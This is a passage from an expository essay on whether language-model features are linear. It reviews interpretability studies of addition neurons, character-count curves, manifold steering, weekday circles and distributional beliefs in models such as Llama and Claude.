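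Which list is better depends on what the later layers treat as separate variables. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence on this for Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 that contribute to addition and fall into separate groups. Each group computes the sum for a different value of T, so one group computes whether the sum is odd or even and another computes its last digit. A network that handled the curve as a whole would not need separate groups. This favours calling the helix a set of linear features, some of them two-dimensional.

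The operation on those features still has to be nonlinear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models combine the circles using formulas such as the one for cos(α + β) in the first section, but they could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. They tested one trained copy of each of three models and did not compare models of different widths.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found also add months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which the months lie.

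The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. Swapping either one worked more than 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18, but much less often just after them. By then the answer was available at the last word of the question, although they couldn't reliably find a circle for it there until layers 22 to 25.

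They also swapped activations between kinds of question. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the sum from a question about six months after August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced different numbers. This is hard to explain if the model had moved around a circle of 12 months, because both sums would be at the same point.

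The result is compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle that encodes the input day or month. A model can get "August" from a circle, convert it to 8, and add without using that circle again. Engels and colleagues tested different models, which may not convert months to numbers. But together the two studies show why editing an input code isn't enough to identify the computation that follows.

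### Curves for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. This requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains.

A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in this count, but the model doesn't store the count along a single line. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. As in the first section's example h = z·u + z²·v, a linear probe can recover a feature even when the network doesn't write it as one scaled direction.

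They tested the curve in two ways. First, they set its subspace to zero in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect elsewhere, unlike removing a random subspace of the same size. Second, they took a sentence with 42 characters on its last line and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions, on two words and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

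Both edits change the straight and curved parts of the code together. If the count is the listed feature, a researcher could isolate the nonlinear part only by flattening the curve into its best-fitting line and checking whether the model still placed line breaks correctly. The study doesn't report this test. If the listed features are instead the six coordinates, the code is linear and g is zero.

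Gurnee and colleagues give a good reason to think flattening the curve would do damage. Certain attention heads compare the current count i with the line width k by taking an inner product. If both numbers were on a line, the inner product would be roughly i·k, which keeps growing with i instead of peaking when i is near k. On a circle, the inner product is cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which is largest when the two angles match. The researchers found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the peak comes when the line is nearly full. The comparison therefore needs a second dimension, but each coordinate can still be a linear feature.

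The curve also has ripples. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, more distant counts have opposing ones, and counts still further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to compression. With 150 dimensions, each count could resemble its neighbours and be orthogonal to all the others. Fitting that arrangement into a few dimensions makes distant counts overlap, and the closest approximation has ripples. They reproduced the ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest.

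This explanation resembles the compass example in the previous section, where the analyst's principal components turned overlapping directions into a circle. Here, however, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by editing only six dimensions. This suggests the network itself packs the counts into a small space, although the detailed test used a single sentence. The simulation shows that packing can produce ripples, but the study did not test whether a larger version of Claude has fewer of them, as the GRU experiments did with wider networks.

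The last step of the task is closer to an ordinary linear code. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the two codes are added, a flat boundary separates cases where the next word fits on the current line from cases where it needs a new one. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

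### Steering along a curve

If a code is curved, steering along the curve may work better than steering in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Steering along the curve kept the model's output probabilities close to ones it produces naturally, while straight-line steering moved them far away. The researchers also searched for edits that would produce natural outputs, and the edits they found stayed close to the same curve.

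This is useful for steering, but it doesn't show that the feature is nonlinear. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, encoded by the two linear features cos θ and sin θ. Two days three steps apart are separated by 154°, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. No day normally lies there, so the unnatural output isn't surprising. Any linear code has this problem when only some combinations of its coordinates occur.

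The results also depend on the layer. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered around the weekday circle at layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 with the same prompts, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They found seven regions, one for each day, where small changes to the activation had little effect. These regions also extended inwards and outwards from the circle. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model treats the days as seven separate states, at least in early layers.

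The names of the seven days could have caused part of this pattern. When Gupta and colleagues excluded every weekday-related word from the output, the pattern became weaker but did not disappear. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural activation. Since there are only seven days, the weekday circle is a poor guide to continuous features.

A model's estimates of an average and a spread are a better test of continuous features. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a bell curve. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the list's average and spread. Its activations traced one curve as the average of the lists changed and another as the spread changed. Steering the activations in a straight line from one average to another also widened the spread of the model's predictions.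 Steering them along the curve changed the average while keeping the spread roughly constant over a limited range.

In a less prominent result that bears more directly on linearity, Sarfati and colleagues tried to reconstruct the activations for every combination of average and spread by adding a contribution from each of the two curves. This worked near the point where the curves crossed, but the errors grew with distance from it. Because the two features' contributions do not simply add, the code has a nonlinear part even if each feature can have several dimensions. A curve alone would not show this, since it can be linear in its coordinates. The code might still be linear in other variables that combine the average and the spread, as the Othello board was in "mine" and "yours". To show that the model uses the nonlinear part, a researcher would have to remove it without changing the two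 curves.

### Whether language models are nearly linear

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues judged that no causal variable was known to have a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, and none of the later studies discussed here overturns that judgement. They accepted that recurrent networks had onion codes, and classed the circles found by Engels and colleagues as linear features with several dimensions. The best candidates for a counterexample are the distance from the centre of the weekday circle and the interaction between average and spread, but both still need an ablation or swap that changes only the nonlinear part.

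Many results support the view that networks are nearly linear in their features. Geiger and colleagues cite work that uses linear methods to find causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, and judgements of truth and grammar, among other tasks. Several apparent exceptions also turned out to be linear when researchers chose different variables or allowed a feature more than one dimension. Networks may use linear codes because any later layer can read them with a weighted sum. An onion code lacks this advantage, and Csordás and colleagues note that it suits recalling a sequence in order or in reverse but doesn't let the network look up an arbitrary position.

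The main counterargument is that linear methods can find only linear features. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is rapidly converging on such methods, and Geiger and colleagues point out that the work they cite assumes linear maps can identify the relevant variables if those variables exist. We therefore can't infer from the successes of these methods what share of a model's features are linear. Csordás and colleagues add that language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small activation vector, so they may be under the same pressure to compress as the smallest GRUs.

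This objection is strong against any claim that all features are linear, but the successes of linear methods are still informative because these methods can fail. On the small GRUs, they failed almost completely. If most of the variables that researchers looked for in language models were like the symbols in an onion code, linear swaps should fail far more often than they appear to. However, it is easy to blame a failed search on choosing the wrong layer or variable. Csordás and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they knew that their networks did the task and that the state had to contain every symbol. For most features of a language model, nobody knows in advance that a given layer must contain them.

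Searching with very flexible nonlinear maps would not fix the bias, because such maps can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. The onion study took a better approach. The researchers looked at the gates, proposed one specific code, and tested it with an edit that could express little else. For the networks with 64 numbers, that edit had about 2,200 adjustable parameters, no more than the failed linear search had.
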